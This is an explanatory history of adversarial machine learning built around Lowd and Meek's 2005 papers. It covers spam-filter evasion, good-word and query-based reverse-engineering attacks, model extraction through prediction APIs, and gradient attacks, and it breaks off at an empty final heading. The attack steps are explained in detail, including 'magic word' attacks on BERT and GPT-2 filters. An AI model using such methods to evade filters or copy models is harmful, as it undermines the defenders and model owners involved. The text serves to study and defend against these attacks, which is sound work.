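# Daniel Lowd's place in the history of adversarial machine learning

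## Spam filters and the 2004 game between classifier and attacker

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make a learned system fail, and how to build systems that withstand such attacks. Daniel Lowd, a professor of computer science at the University of Oregon, wrote two of the field's early papers in 2005 with Christopher Meek of Microsoft Research. Both papers concern spammers who learn an email filter's weak points by sending it test messages.

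According to his curriculum vitae, Lowd began his doctorate at the University of Washington in 2003 under Pedro Domingos, spent the summer of 2004 as an intern with Meek, and finished the degree in 2010. He did part of the 2005 work while visiting Microsoft Research. That work responded to *Adversarial Classification*, a 2004 paper from his own department in which Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between the filter and the spammer. They thank Lowd for comments on a draft. They left open how a spammer who does not already know the filter could learn enough to beat it.

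### How a linear spam filter works

A linear classifier adds up a weight for each feature of an input and flags the input if the sum exceeds a threshold. In a spam filter, most of the features are words. For example, a filter could have a threshold of 1.0 and weights for only six words: cheap 0.8, mortgage 0.6, pills 0.5, thesis −0.6, meeting −0.5 and lunch −0.1.

The message "cheap mortgage pills" scores 1.9, so the filter blocks it. Suppose the spammer may only add words, to keep the sales pitch intact. The added words must lower the score by at least 0.9. No single word is enough, and the only pair that works is "thesis" and "meeting", which lowers the score to 0.8. The message now reads strangely, but it still advertises pills, and it gets through. This is an evasion attack, in which an attacker changes an input so that an already trained model misclassifies it.

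A naive Bayes filter counts the messages that contain each word to calculate the word's weight. The weight is the logarithm of a ratio, the share of spam messages that contain the word divided by the share of legitimate messages that contain it. A word that occurs in 6% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1. If the percentages were swapped, the weight would be −1.1. The method is "naive" because it assumes that the words in a message are independent once it is known whether the message is spam. That assumption lets the filter multiply the ratios or, as Lowd and Meek explain in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, add their logarithms and compare the sum with a threshold. By 2004 naive Bayes was the usual choice for spam filtering, which is one reason Dalvi and colleagues worked with it.

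### Earlier attacks

Spammers had independently discovered the trick of adding innocent words to their messages. In *So Far, So Good*, the programmer Paul Graham (2003) reported that they were trying it on Bayesian filters but that it was not working yet, as his own filtering rate was still above 99.7%.

In January 2004 John Graham-Cumming, of the POPFile filter project, described two attacks at a spam conference at MIT. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) summarises the results. When he added random words to a short spam, only 0.04% of the messages got through. In the other attack, each message contained a web bug, a remote image that loads from the sender's server when someone opens the mail. The web bugs showed him which messages had got through, and he trained a second Bayesian filter on the words in those messages. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he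 had a small set of words that could get a spam past the filter. He judged this attack impractical, and a mail program can stop it by refusing to load remote images.

Attack results in 2004 varied considerably between filters. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu made 1,000 variants of one short spam, adding 100 common English words to each. The filter SpamBayes accepted 943 of them as legitimate, while the filter CRM114 accepted none.

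The theory of learning against an adversary predates this work. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1988), Kearns and Li studied a learner whose adversary has unlimited computing power and, with some fixed probability, replaces a training example with anything it likes. They credit Leslie Valiant with starting this line of study, which theorists still pursue, for instance in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025). Kearns and Li proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below ε unless the adversary corrupts less than a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the examples. For a guarantee of 90% accuracy, the limit is about 9% of the examples. The proof takes two rules that disagree only on rare cases and shows that, above this limit, the adversary can make the training data look the same whichever rule is true.

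When the field began is open to argument. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) call the paper by Dalvi and colleagues the first seminal work they know of, though they mention earlier experiments in which fake fingerprints fooled biometric scanners. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates evasion attacks to Kearns and Li. That is hard to reconcile with their 1988 paper, in which the adversary corrupts training examples and never changes an input to the finished model. Dalvi and colleagues have the better claim to the first work on evasion, and they also worked out how the filter should respond.

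### The payoffs

Their model gives each player a table of payoffs. In the spam experiments, the filter earns 1 for each message it sorts correctly and loses 1 for each spam it lets through. It loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message it blocks, depending on the experiment, because losing a legitimate email is far worse than seeing another ad. The spammer earns 20 for each spam that gets through and nothing for the rest.

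The general model also assigns costs to both players' actions. The filter incurs a cost for each feature it measures, which hardly matters in email but would matter in counter-terrorism, where measuring can take people and expensive equipment. The spammer incurs a cost for each feature changed, and the cost of turning one message into another is the sum of these. This cost represents lost sales as much as effort, because spam edited beyond recognition no longer sells anything. The spammer tries to maximise the average payoff minus the average cost, and therefore leaves a message alone if disguising it would cost more than the disguise would earn. The model assumes that the spammer cannot change legitimate mail.

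The standard way to solve such a game is to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Dalvi and colleagues state that one always exists in a special case, where each possible change to a message either carries a penalty of one unit or is impossible. They thought the search was hopeless in general. Even with the six words of the invented filter, there are 64 possible messages and 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) ways to sort them into spam and legitimate mail. They also doubted that real opponents play optimally, as an equilibrium requires. Instead, they had the players move in turn. The filter learns as if nobody were attacking it, the spammer makes the best response to that filter, and the filter then makes the best response to that spammer.

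### The spammer's move

Call the amount by which a blocked message exceeds the threshold its gap. For "cheap mortgage pills" the gap is 0.9. For every feature *i* and every new value *v* the spammer could give it, let *W*(*i*, *v*) be the cost of the change and *G*(*i*, *v*) the amount by which it lowers the score. Let δ(*i*, *v*) be 1 if the spammer makes the change and 0 otherwise. The spammer's problem is then to

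minimise Σ *W*(*i*, *v*) δ(*i*, *v*)

subject to Σ *G*(*i*, *v*) δ(*i*, *v*) ≥ gap,

with at most one new value for each feature. This is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Dalvi and colleagues call the resulting message the minimum cost camouflage of the original.

When every added word costs the same, the attacker can add the words that lower the spam score most, such as "thesis" and "meeting" above, until the score is low enough. When costs differ, the problem contains the knapsack problem, which is to pack the best load under a weight limit, and nobody knows a fast exact method for that. Dalvi and colleagues get round this by rounding scores to whole units. Their algorithm then finds the lowest-cost way to close a gap of each size using only the first feature, then the first two, and so on. The running time is proportional to the gap times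 the number of available changes, and finer rounding can make the answer as exact as needed.

### The filter's reply

A filter that expects camouflage can reason backwards from the message it receives. The spammer's editing alters only one of the probabilities in the naive Bayes calculation, the probability that a spam message looks like the one that has arrived. If *x*′ is that message, the corrected value is

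*P*ₐ(*x*′ | spam) = Σ *P*(*x* | spam) + *I*(*x*′) *P*(*x*′ | spam).

The sum runs over every other message *x* that the spammer would have disguised as *x*′. The factor *I*(*x*′) is 1 if a spammer who had written *x*′ would send it unchanged, and 0 if not.

The old filter scores the message "cheap mortgage pills thesis meeting" at 0.8 and lets it in. The new one also counts the spam messages that an attacker would have changed into this one. These are "cheap mortgage pills" and the two versions that already contained either "thesis" or "meeting" and needed only the other word. Adding their probabilities can be enough for the filter to classify the message as spam. With a real vocabulary, the list of possible originals is far too long to search, so Dalvi and colleagues undo one change at a time and add up the probabilities of only the originals found that way. This gives a lower bound on the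 true sum, and it worked well in their experiments. Researchers later came to rely on adversarial training, a more direct defence that trains a model on simulated attacks with the correct labels.

A spammer who can add two extra words never sends just "cheap mortgage pills", so the factor *I*(*x*′) makes the new filter treat a message with only those words as legitimate. Dalvi and colleagues noticed that some honest mail the old filter blocked now gets through. But a spammer who didn't disguise anything would get through too.

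### The Ling-Spam test

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. With a penalty of 10 for blocking legitimate mail, the payoffs imply that the filter should block a message only when it is more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as not. Raising the penalty to 1,000 raises this threshold to about 500, and naive Bayes then misses 165 spam messages instead of 94, even without an attack.

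They gave the spammer three kinds of move. One was to add words at a cost of 1 each, so that the payoff of 20 would cover up to 20 words. Another was to add words at 0.1 per character, which allows 200 characters. The last was to replace words with synonyms from WordNet, an electronic dictionary, at 1 per replacement. These are the results at a penalty of 10:

| Spammer's move | Spam missed, naive Bayes | Legitimate mail blocked, naive Bayes | Spam missed, adversary-aware filter | Legitimate mail blocked, adversary-aware filter |
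|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 2 | – | – |
| Add words | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Add words, paying by the character | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Swap synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

Twenty extra words were enough to defeat ordinary naive Bayes completely. The adversary-aware filter recovered almost all of the lost accuracy, missing 93 spam messages and blocking no legitimate mail. It performed less well against synonyms, but still far better than the ordinary filter.

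The recovery is impressive, but the test favored the filter. The spam was disguised with the same algorithm that the filter was designed to counter, so the experiment shows that the filter works against that attack. It provides little evidence of how the filter would perform against a spammer who picks words by some other method, or who knows that the filter has changed.

### Why the repeated game oscillated

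Real spammers do not stop after one move, so Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for repeated rounds, using Ling-Spam and the version in which the spammer adds words. To simplify the game, they had the spammer fit a new naive Bayes model to the current filter's decisions in each round and attack that model, and the filter based its reply on the same model. The adversary-aware filter beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but its average payoff never settled and kept alternating between two values.

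Suppose the spammer facing the invented filter adds "thesis" and "meeting" to every message. Those words become common in spam, so the next model no longer gives them strongly negative weights, and the spammer switches to other words. Once "thesis" and "meeting" have disappeared from spam, the following model gives them strongly negative weights again, and the spammer returns to them.

### The assumptions

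Later work criticized three of the paper's assumptions. One is that the training data are clean, so the spammer alters only messages that arrive after the filter has been trained. Kearns and Li had already studied an adversary who can corrupt the training data, and such tampering later became a large research subject. Another is that the spammer believes the filter is unaware of any attack. The adversary-aware filter depends on this assumption because it works backwards from the camouflage such a spammer would choose, and a spammer who knew the filter anticipated attacks would choose differently.

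The assumption that mattered most to Lowd is that each side knows the other's parameters. The spammer knows every word weight and the threshold, and the filter's designer knows the spammer's cost for each change. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that this was unlikely in practice, but thought each player could usually roughly guess the other's position. They left the case of incomplete information to future work. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic, because real attackers have to learn about a classifier through prior knowledge, observation and experiment.

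## Lowd and Meek's 2005 papers on learning a filter's weak points by queries

A spammer who cannot see the word weights inside an email provider's filter can still open an account with the provider, send it test messages and see which ones get through. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek analyzed how close such a spammer could come to finding the smallest change that would get a given message through. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, they tested a more practical attack, in which the spammer collects words that help get almost any message past the filter. They admitted that solving spammers' problems might seem counterproductive, but believed that nobody could fix a classifier's weaknesses without first finding them.

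### The ACRE problem

Lowd and Meek named the task adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE. The attacker can send the classifier any input and see the label it returns, but not the score used to assign it. Learning theorists call each such query a membership query. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and neither is hard to find.

The attacker also has a cost function, as in the 2004 game. Let *b* be the message the spammer would most like to send. The cost of sending *x* instead is

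*a*(*x*) = Σ *a*ᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|,

where *x*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the values of feature *i* in the two messages and *a*ᵢ is the cost of changing that feature by one unit. Deleting the name of the product, for example, should cost more than deleting most other words. In the simplest version, every change costs 1.

Let *c*(*x*) be 1 if the classifier blocks *x* and 0 if it lets *x* through. The minimal adversarial cost is the cost of the cheapest message that gets through:

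MAC(*c*, *a*) = min { *a*(*x*) : *c*(*x*) = 0 }.

If each added or deleted word counts as 1, the minimal adversarial cost for "cheap mortgage pills" against the invented filter is 2, because no single change gets the message through.

Lowd and Meek call a family of classifiers ACRE *k*-learnable if an attacker has a method that always finds a message that gets through and has a cost at most *k* times the minimum, using polynomially many queries. The number of queries must grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of the space needed to write down the classifier and the two starting messages. Trying every combination of *n* words would not qualify, because there are 2ⁿ combinations.

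An ACRE attacker needs only one input that gets through the filter and is close to the one the attacker wanted to send, whereas a learner in the standard theory has to predict the labels of most inputs drawn from some distribution. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues showed that the attacker's task can take far fewer queries. They studied classifiers for which either the blocked inputs or the allowed ones form a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes. Learning the boundary of such a region can take exponentially many queries, but they needed only polynomially many to find an input that got through and was nearly as close as possible to the one the attacker wanted to send.

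Some classifiers resist any such attack. For example, a filter might let through exactly two messages, where the attacker already has one but would prefer to send the other. It blocks every other message, so the attacker can only guess. Nobody would use this filter for email, but it shows that no method works against every classifier.

### Linear classifiers with continuous features

When the features are continuous, an attacker can evade a linear classifier with a change at most 1 + ε times the size of the smallest one that would work, for any ε above zero. This holds even if changes to some features count more heavily than changes to others.

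The attacker starts with the blocked input and changes its features one at a time to match the allowed input, until the label changes. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. The attacker repeatedly halves the range of values for that feature to find the boundary almost exactly, then steps back from it by one unit. From there, the attacker varies each of the other features in turn and measures how far it must move to change the label. If one feature has to move ten times as far as another, it has a tenth of the weight.

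The attacker then needs to change only one feature, the one with the most weight per unit of cost. Suppose one feature lowers the score by 2 per unit at a cost of 1, and another lowers it by 3 per unit at a cost of 2. The first lowers the score more for the same cost, however far the score has to fall. The attacker starts from the ideal input and changes that feature until the label flips. Because this method estimates all the weights, it does more than the ACRE problem requires, and researchers later used it to copy models.

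### Linear classifiers with yes/no features

The spam filters in these papers record only whether a word is present, so a spammer can change each word's feature just once. The strategy of changing a single feature therefore fails when one strong word is not enough to get a message past the filter.

Learning the weights also becomes much harder. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given feature can ever change the label is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a fast general method for it. Consider a classifier with weights 3, 5 and 8, a threshold of 11, and an extra feature with a weight of 0.5. The extra feature matters only when the other weights present add up to exactly 11, as 3 and 8 do. Checking whether any combination of weights adds up to exactly the threshold is the subset sum problem, a standard NP-complete problem.

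An attacker without this knowledge can still use a simple search. If every change counts equally, the search always finds a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts from the legitimate message and lists the changes that would turn the ideal spam into it. The attacker then tries to undo each change, and to replace any two changes with a single new one, keeping the result whenever the message still gets through. The search stops when neither step helps.

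To see why this works, suppose a spam is 12 points over the threshold and the best disguise needs three changes. At least one of those three must lower the score by 4 or more. Now suppose the search has stopped at seven changes. Undoing any one of them would put the spam back over the threshold, so any six lower the score by less than 12. If those six are divided into three pairs, at least one pair lowers it by less than 4. Replacing that pair with the change worth 4 or more would leave a six-change disguise that still gets through, so the search could not have stopped at seven. The full proof also handles changes that appear in both disguises.

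On the invented filter, the search starts from "lunch", which is four changes away from "cheap mortgage pills". Restoring "cheap" and deleting "lunch" both keep the message legitimate, while restoring either "mortgage" or "pills" gets it blocked. The search ends with the one-word message "cheap", which is two changes from the original, the fewest that get past the filter. That message no longer mentions the pills it was meant to advertise. The guarantee depends on weighting all changes equally, so deleting the product's name counts the same as adding "thesis".

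### The test on Hotmail filters

Lowd and Meek tried a faster version of this search on two filters, one naive Bayes and one maximum entropy. A maximum entropy filter, which is the same as logistic regression, is a linear filter that sets all its weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. They trained both filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail volunteers had labelled, using almost 290,000 yes/no features. Each filter blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that Lowd and Meek attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes.

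The attacker could use 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 most common English words in the training data, or 1,000 random words. Lowd and Meek ran the search 1,000 times for each filter and word list. The median disguise cost at most 17% more than the lowest-cost one, and none cost over 50% more, well below the 100% that the theorem allows.

With the full dictionary, disguising one spam took a median of 23 changes and 261,000 queries against naive Bayes, and 10 changes and 119,000 queries against maximum entropy. Shorter word lists cut the queries to about a tenth and added at most 11 changes to the median.

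These figures exclude failed runs. In 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy, the attacker never found a first pair of messages that differed in one feature and got different labels. The attacker could swap only words in the body of the email, and sometimes the other features decided the label. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could avoid this problem by editing the subject line or starting from different messages. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

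### Good word attacks

In a good word attack, a spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail to a spam message to get it past the filter. Spammers send many different pitches, each to millions of people, so a reusable list of such words helps them more than the best possible changes to a single message.

Suppose a spammer doesn't know the invented filter's weights. The spammer starts with a legitimate message, "lunch", and changes it one word at a time towards a blocked message, "cheap mortgage pills". Deleting "lunch" leaves an empty message, which the filter lets through. It also lets "cheap" through, but blocks the next version, "cheap mortgage". That message scores 1.4, though the spammer sees only the label.

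The spammer now adds single words to "cheap mortgage". "Thesis" lowers the score to 0.8 and "meeting" lowers it to 0.9, so both versions get through. "Lunch" lowers it only to 1.3, and the filter still blocks the message. After six queries, the spammer knows two good words, and adding both to the original spam gets it through. The spammer would have learned nothing by testing single words on the original spam, because its score of 1.9 is too high for any one word to change the label.

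Lowd and Meek call this the First-N attack because it stops after finding *n* good words. Their Best-N attack also looks for the strongest ones. The spammer adds a spammy word to the barely blocked message and repeats the tests, so that only the stronger good words get it through. Repeating this with many spammy words narrows the list. The Best-N attack fails on the invented filter because the only spammy word left, "pills", raises the score too far for either good word to offset.

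They compared these attacks with guesses made without any queries. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so much spam already contained random words. Common English words helped, but a typical spam needed at least 845 of them. The best guesses were words common in ordinary English but rare in a public archive of spam.

The table gives the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of queries in brackets.

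| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First-N | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best-N | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The first row somewhat understates how many words a spammer might need, because it uses a different word source for each filter, and a spammer who gets no feedback can't know which source to use. The 112 words against naive Bayes came from Reuters news articles, but that source required 735 against the maximum entropy filter. The 149 words against the maximum entropy filter came from Usenet discussions, which required 257 against naive Bayes.

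Whether 60,000 queries are worth sending depends on the target. Lowd and Meek considered even 100,000 reasonable for a list that gets 10 million emails past a filter, but thought 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Graham-Cumming concluded that spammers should get no feedback, not even bounce messages. That is good advice for a filter on someone's own computer, but much less useful to a provider whose customers all share a filter, since the spammer can become a customer.

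### Why the more accurate filter was easier to fool

When both filters blocked 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes. But nine well-chosen words were enough to get half of its blocked spam through.

The most extreme weights explain this. Lowd and Meek scaled each filter so that the median blocked spam scored 1 above the threshold. On that scale, the most negative weight in the maximum entropy filter was −0.63, so a single feature could provide 63% of the score reduction needed to get a typical spam past the filter. In the naive Bayes filter, the most negative weight was only −0.13. The average negative weights were almost identical, at −0.023 and −0.024. A spammer who has to guess will rarely find the extreme weights and so gains little from them, but one who can send queries can search for them.

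They also trained a maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. Attacks on it needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to fool than naive Bayes. They expected that shrinking the weights further would reduce accuracy on ordinary mail. In *Adversarial Statistical Relational AI*, Lowd (2016) still recommended avoiding high weights on any feature if an adversary can change some of the features.

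### Retraining as a defence

Lowd and Meek considered several defences. A filter could look for strings of unrelated words, but spammers can find ordinary paragraphs online that contain the words they need. It could deliberately give some wrong answers, but spammers can repeat their queries and average the results, and the wrong answers also hurt honest users. The only defence they found effective was frequent retraining, so that good words lose their effect when spammers overuse them.

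To test this, they split 10,000 newer messages in half. In the first half, they disguised the spam with random picks from a list of 1,000 good words, adding words until each message got through or had 100 extra words. If 100 words were not enough, they kept the original spam. They added copies of this half to the training data, retrained the filters and tested them on the other half. The table shows how much less spam each filter blocked under attack than it did originally with no attack. A negative number means it blocked more.

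| Filter and word list | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, First-N | 62.52% | −0.02% |
| Naive Bayes, Best-N | 87.22% | −1.38% |
| Maximum entropy, First-N | 99.76% | −0.30% |
| Maximum entropy, Best-N | 99.94% | 0.15% |

The attack had made the maximum entropy filter practically useless, and retraining restored it almost completely. But Lowd and Meek do not report repeating the search for good words against the retrained filters. The experiment shows that a filter can be retrained to ignore a list of words already used against it, but not how many queries a spammer would need to find another list. Lowd and Meek also chose the number of copies based on results on the test data, which probably makes the figures look somewhat better than they should.

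Lowd and Meek called the experiment preliminary and wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. The repeated game of Dalvi and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, because the spammer kept switching words and the filter never ended the contest. Retraining also exposes the filter to poisoning attacks, in which an adversary tampers with its training data.

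### Splitting the message

Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008) later proposed a defence against added good words in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks on Spam Filters*. They divided each email into parts and trained a form of logistic regression to treat the email as spam if any part looked like spam. In their best version, the parts were the email's spammy words, neutral words and legitimate-looking words. The added good words all went into the last part, where they could not dilute the spammy ones.

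They used 36,674 emails from a public collection, always training on older mail and testing on newer mail. They added up to 500 good words to half of the spam and set each filter so that 90% of the messages it flagged were spam. With 500 added words, the share of spam caught fell from 98.6% to 56.7% for ordinary logistic regression and from 98.4% to 50.0% for naive Bayes. Half of the spam carried no added words, so a filter that missed every disguised message would still catch about 50%. The split filter's share fell only from 96.3% to 92.7%, though without an attack it caught about two percentage points less spam than the other two filters.

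Jorgensen and colleagues also confirmed that retraining helps, but noted that it works only if later attacks use the same good words. Their own split filter needed no examples of attacks, but it was not safe from a spammer with perfect knowledge. When they added every good word that the filters recognised to every spam, the split filter caught 74.3% and ordinary logistic regression 5.7%, and they considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes. They picked the good words by frequency, without sending queries to the split filter, and they left out the obvious countermove of misspelling the spammy words.

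Research on attacking spam filters concentrated on good word attacks for a long time, as Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) found in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, tried a later version of the attack on filters built from the older language models BERT and GPT-2. They found 11 "magic words" for one email collection and 23 for another by attacking a simpler classifier. Every spam message got through when the words came first, but at most about 10% did when they came last. Tang and Li attribute the difference to the way early context affects the models. A simpler explanation is that their filters read only the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each message, so words at the front could push the sales pitch past that limit.

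### What the 2005 papers left open

Lowd and Meek proved their main results only for linear classifiers, and asked which other kinds would be provably hard to attack. Their algorithms also need a filter that always gives the same answer to the same message. They argued that repeated queries would overcome random errors, but did not work out when an attack would still work despite noise.

The theory also assumes that the attacker knows which features the classifier uses and can set them at will. Lowd and Meek relaxed this assumption in the Hotmail test by limiting the attacker mostly to words that anyone could guess. They left open how an attacker might discover the features of an unfamiliar system, and what an attacker could learn by observation alone when queries are impractical.

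## How later researchers used, repeated and overlooked the early work

Computer security researchers cited both of Lowd and Meek's papers within a year. They later extended the theory to other classifiers, and in 2016 a different group used the query method to copy models. The researchers who found in 2013 that tiny changes to a picture could fool a neural network seem to have worked independently of this earlier research.

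### A classification of attacks

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues classified attacks on learning systems in three ways. The most important distinction is between causative attacks, which alter the training data, and exploratory attacks, which only probe and exploit the finished model. They also separated integrity attacks, which let harmful inputs through, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable. Finally, they distinguished targeted attacks, which focus on one particular input, from indiscriminate attacks, which can use any input that works.

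In 2006, Barreno and colleagues mentioned the 2005 papers only as related work. In *The security of machine learning* (2010), they classed both as exploratory integrity attacks, since the spammer never touches the training data and wants spam to get through. They listed ACRE only as a targeted attack, but good word attacks as both targeted and indiscriminate. That makes sense, because an ACRE attacker starts from one message, while a list of good words can disguise one spam message or thousands. Barreno and colleagues preferred to study attacks on training data, which they considered unique to learning systems and potentially more harmful.

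Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, added privacy violations, in which the attacker uses a system's answers to infer confidential information.

### Beyond linear filters

Nelson and colleagues developed an evasion method for classifiers with a convex region. The method requires continuous features, and it works on linear filters and on anomaly detectors that accept only what falls inside a sphere around normal data.

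When the blocked region is the convex one, the attacker can search for the lowest cost that gets past the filter. Suppose a disguise that costs 16 gets through, and the attacker knows that the filter blocks everything that costs 1 or less. The attacker next tries a cost of 4, the geometric mean. The inputs that cost at most 4 form a diamond around the original, and each corner of the diamond changes only one feature. If the filter blocks every corner, it also blocks everything between them, because the blocked region is convex, so the minimum is above 4. If any corner gets through, the minimum is at most 4. Five such rounds bring the attacker within 10% of the minimum, and each round takes at most two queries per feature.

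Nelson and colleagues' method needs fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's, even against a linear classifier. The attacker never works out the classifier's weights, so Nelson and colleagues dropped the term "reverse engineering" and called the problem near-optimal evasion. They conceded that their attacker is easier to notice, because the queries start from the message the attacker wants to send.

Stevens and Lowd (2013) returned to yes/no features in *On the Hardness of Evading Combinations of Linear Classifiers*. They studied filters that combine several linear tests, for example by blocking a message if any one test flags it. They proved that evading such a filter takes exponentially many queries in the worst case. But if no two tests share a feature, an attacker can adapt the methods that work on a single linear filter.

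In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) proved that an attacker can efficiently copy any classifier that a defender can efficiently learn, a result that seems more favourable to attackers. The attacker collects messages along with the filter's decisions about them, then runs a learning algorithm that treats those decisions as the correct labels. The filter itself is a classifier of the right type that fits these labels perfectly, so with enough messages the algorithm finds a close match.

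They presented this as a significant generalisation of the ACRE results, but a good copy does not always help with evasion, because it only has to agree with the filter on typical messages. In the earlier example, the filter lets through exactly two messages, and the attacker already has one of them. A copy that blocks everything except that one will almost always agree with the filter, but it does not help the attacker find the other message.

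Vorobeychik and Li also studied random answers, which Lowd and Meek had discussed only briefly. Suppose a defender has two classifiers with error rates of 2% and 3%, which disagree on 4% of messages. If the defender chooses between them with a fair coin for each message, the attacker's best single copy will mismatch the defender's answers 2% of the time, but the defender's own error rate will rise from 2% to 2.5%. In this model the best choice is almost always either the fair coin or the better classifier alone, because the attacker's mismatches and the defender's added errors both grow in proportion to how often the defender uses the worse classifier, up to half the time.

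In the researchers' model of the attacks themselves, choosing between the two classifiers by coin flip worked best against targeted attacks, while using one classifier was typically best against indiscriminate ones. In their tests on Enron email, randomising made the filter harder to copy, but the benefit faded as the training data grew and the two classifiers became more alike.

### Copying models

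By 2016 several companies sold access to machine learning models online. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) studied model extraction, or using a model's answers to build a copy of it. A customer could use the copy to avoid paying for each prediction, to learn about private training data or to plan an evasion attack.

Most of the services returned a confidence value with each label, which made copying easy. A logistic regression model with *d* features has *d* weights and a threshold. Each confidence value gives the attacker one linear equation in these *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 queries are normally enough to solve for them. Tramèr and colleagues trained a digit-recognition model on Amazon's service, then copied it with 650 queries in 70 seconds for 7 cents. The copy matched the original on every input they tested.

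The obvious defence is to return only labels, which leaves the attacker in the situation Lowd and Meek had analysed. Tramèr and colleagues therefore tried what they called "the Lowd-Meek attack", which finds points on a linear classifier's boundary and calculates the weights from them. It needed about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, about 50 times as many as solving equations did. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, 5,650 queries would have cost 57 cents.

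They extended the attack to some classifiers with curved boundaries by rewriting them as linear classifiers with more features. They also generalised it to any type of model by searching for points near the boundary and training a new model on the answers. A third method, adaptive retraining, usually worked better than the second. The attacker trains a rough copy, queries the inputs where the copy's predictions are least certain, and trains it again. The table shows how many queries adaptive retraining needed when the service returned only labels.

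| Model copied | Average queries | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 827 | over 99% |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 2,050 | over 99% |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 26,000 | over 99.9% |
| Neural network | 108,200 | 99.2% on test data |

The neural networks that Tramèr and colleagues copied were tiny, with about 1,100 parameters on average. The researchers allowed 100 queries per parameter, and choosing the queries carefully gave little advantage over choosing them at random. Because the networks were so small, these results are little guide to how many queries it would take to copy a large one.

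The goal had also changed. Lowd and Meek wanted one low-cost input that would get past the classifier, while Tramèr and colleagues wanted a copy of the model that would agree with the original almost everywhere, which they considered harder.

In the NIST report *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) list model extraction as a privacy attack on predictive systems such as classifiers. For generative systems, they list the extraction of prompts and data instead.

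### Gradient attacks

In the early 2010s, a growing number of researchers thought nonlinear classifiers might resist evasion better than linear ones. According to Biggio and Roli, Šrndić and Laskov believed this when they proposed a detector for malicious PDF files in 2013. The two then worked with Biggio, Corona and colleagues on *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), which showed that an attacker could easily fool nonlinear classifiers as well.

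In the invented linear filter, adding "thesis" lowers the score by 0.6 whatever else the message contains. In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of a change depends on the rest of the input. The attacker therefore calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change to each feature would affect the current input's score. The attacker takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, then recalculates the gradient and repeats. Biggio and colleagues used this method against support vector machines and neural networks, on PDF malware and handwritten digits.

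*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) reports that an attacker who does not know the model can train a substitute on similar data and attack that instead. Graham-Cumming had done much the same with his second Bayesian filter in 2004. The gradient attack grew out of the earlier security research, and one of its authors, Blaine Nelson, had helped write the Berkeley classification and extend ACRE.

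Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had a different motive. They wanted to understand what image-recognition networks learn, and in particular whether a network gives the same label to two almost identical pictures. For a picture *x* and a wrong label *l*, they looked for the smallest change *r* that would make the network *f* give that label:

minimise ‖*r*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*,

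with every pixel kept within its normal range. An exact solution is hard to find for a neural network. They instead minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's error on the wrong label, and adjusted the weighting until they found a small change that worked.

For every picture they tried, they found a change that was hard to see but made the network misclassify it. In one set of examples, AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich. Random changes were far less effective. Noise that made handwritten digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while much smaller, deliberately chosen changes reduced accuracy to zero. Lowd and Meek had found a similar contrast between random words and well-chosen ones.

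Szegedy and colleagues named these altered inputs adversarial examples. In presenting their experiments, they cite 13 works in connection with subjects such as vision, speech and language, and none as security research. They most likely made the discovery independently, given their different motive and the lack of any citation to the spam papers, although they may still have heard of those papers.

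### What the image researchers repeated

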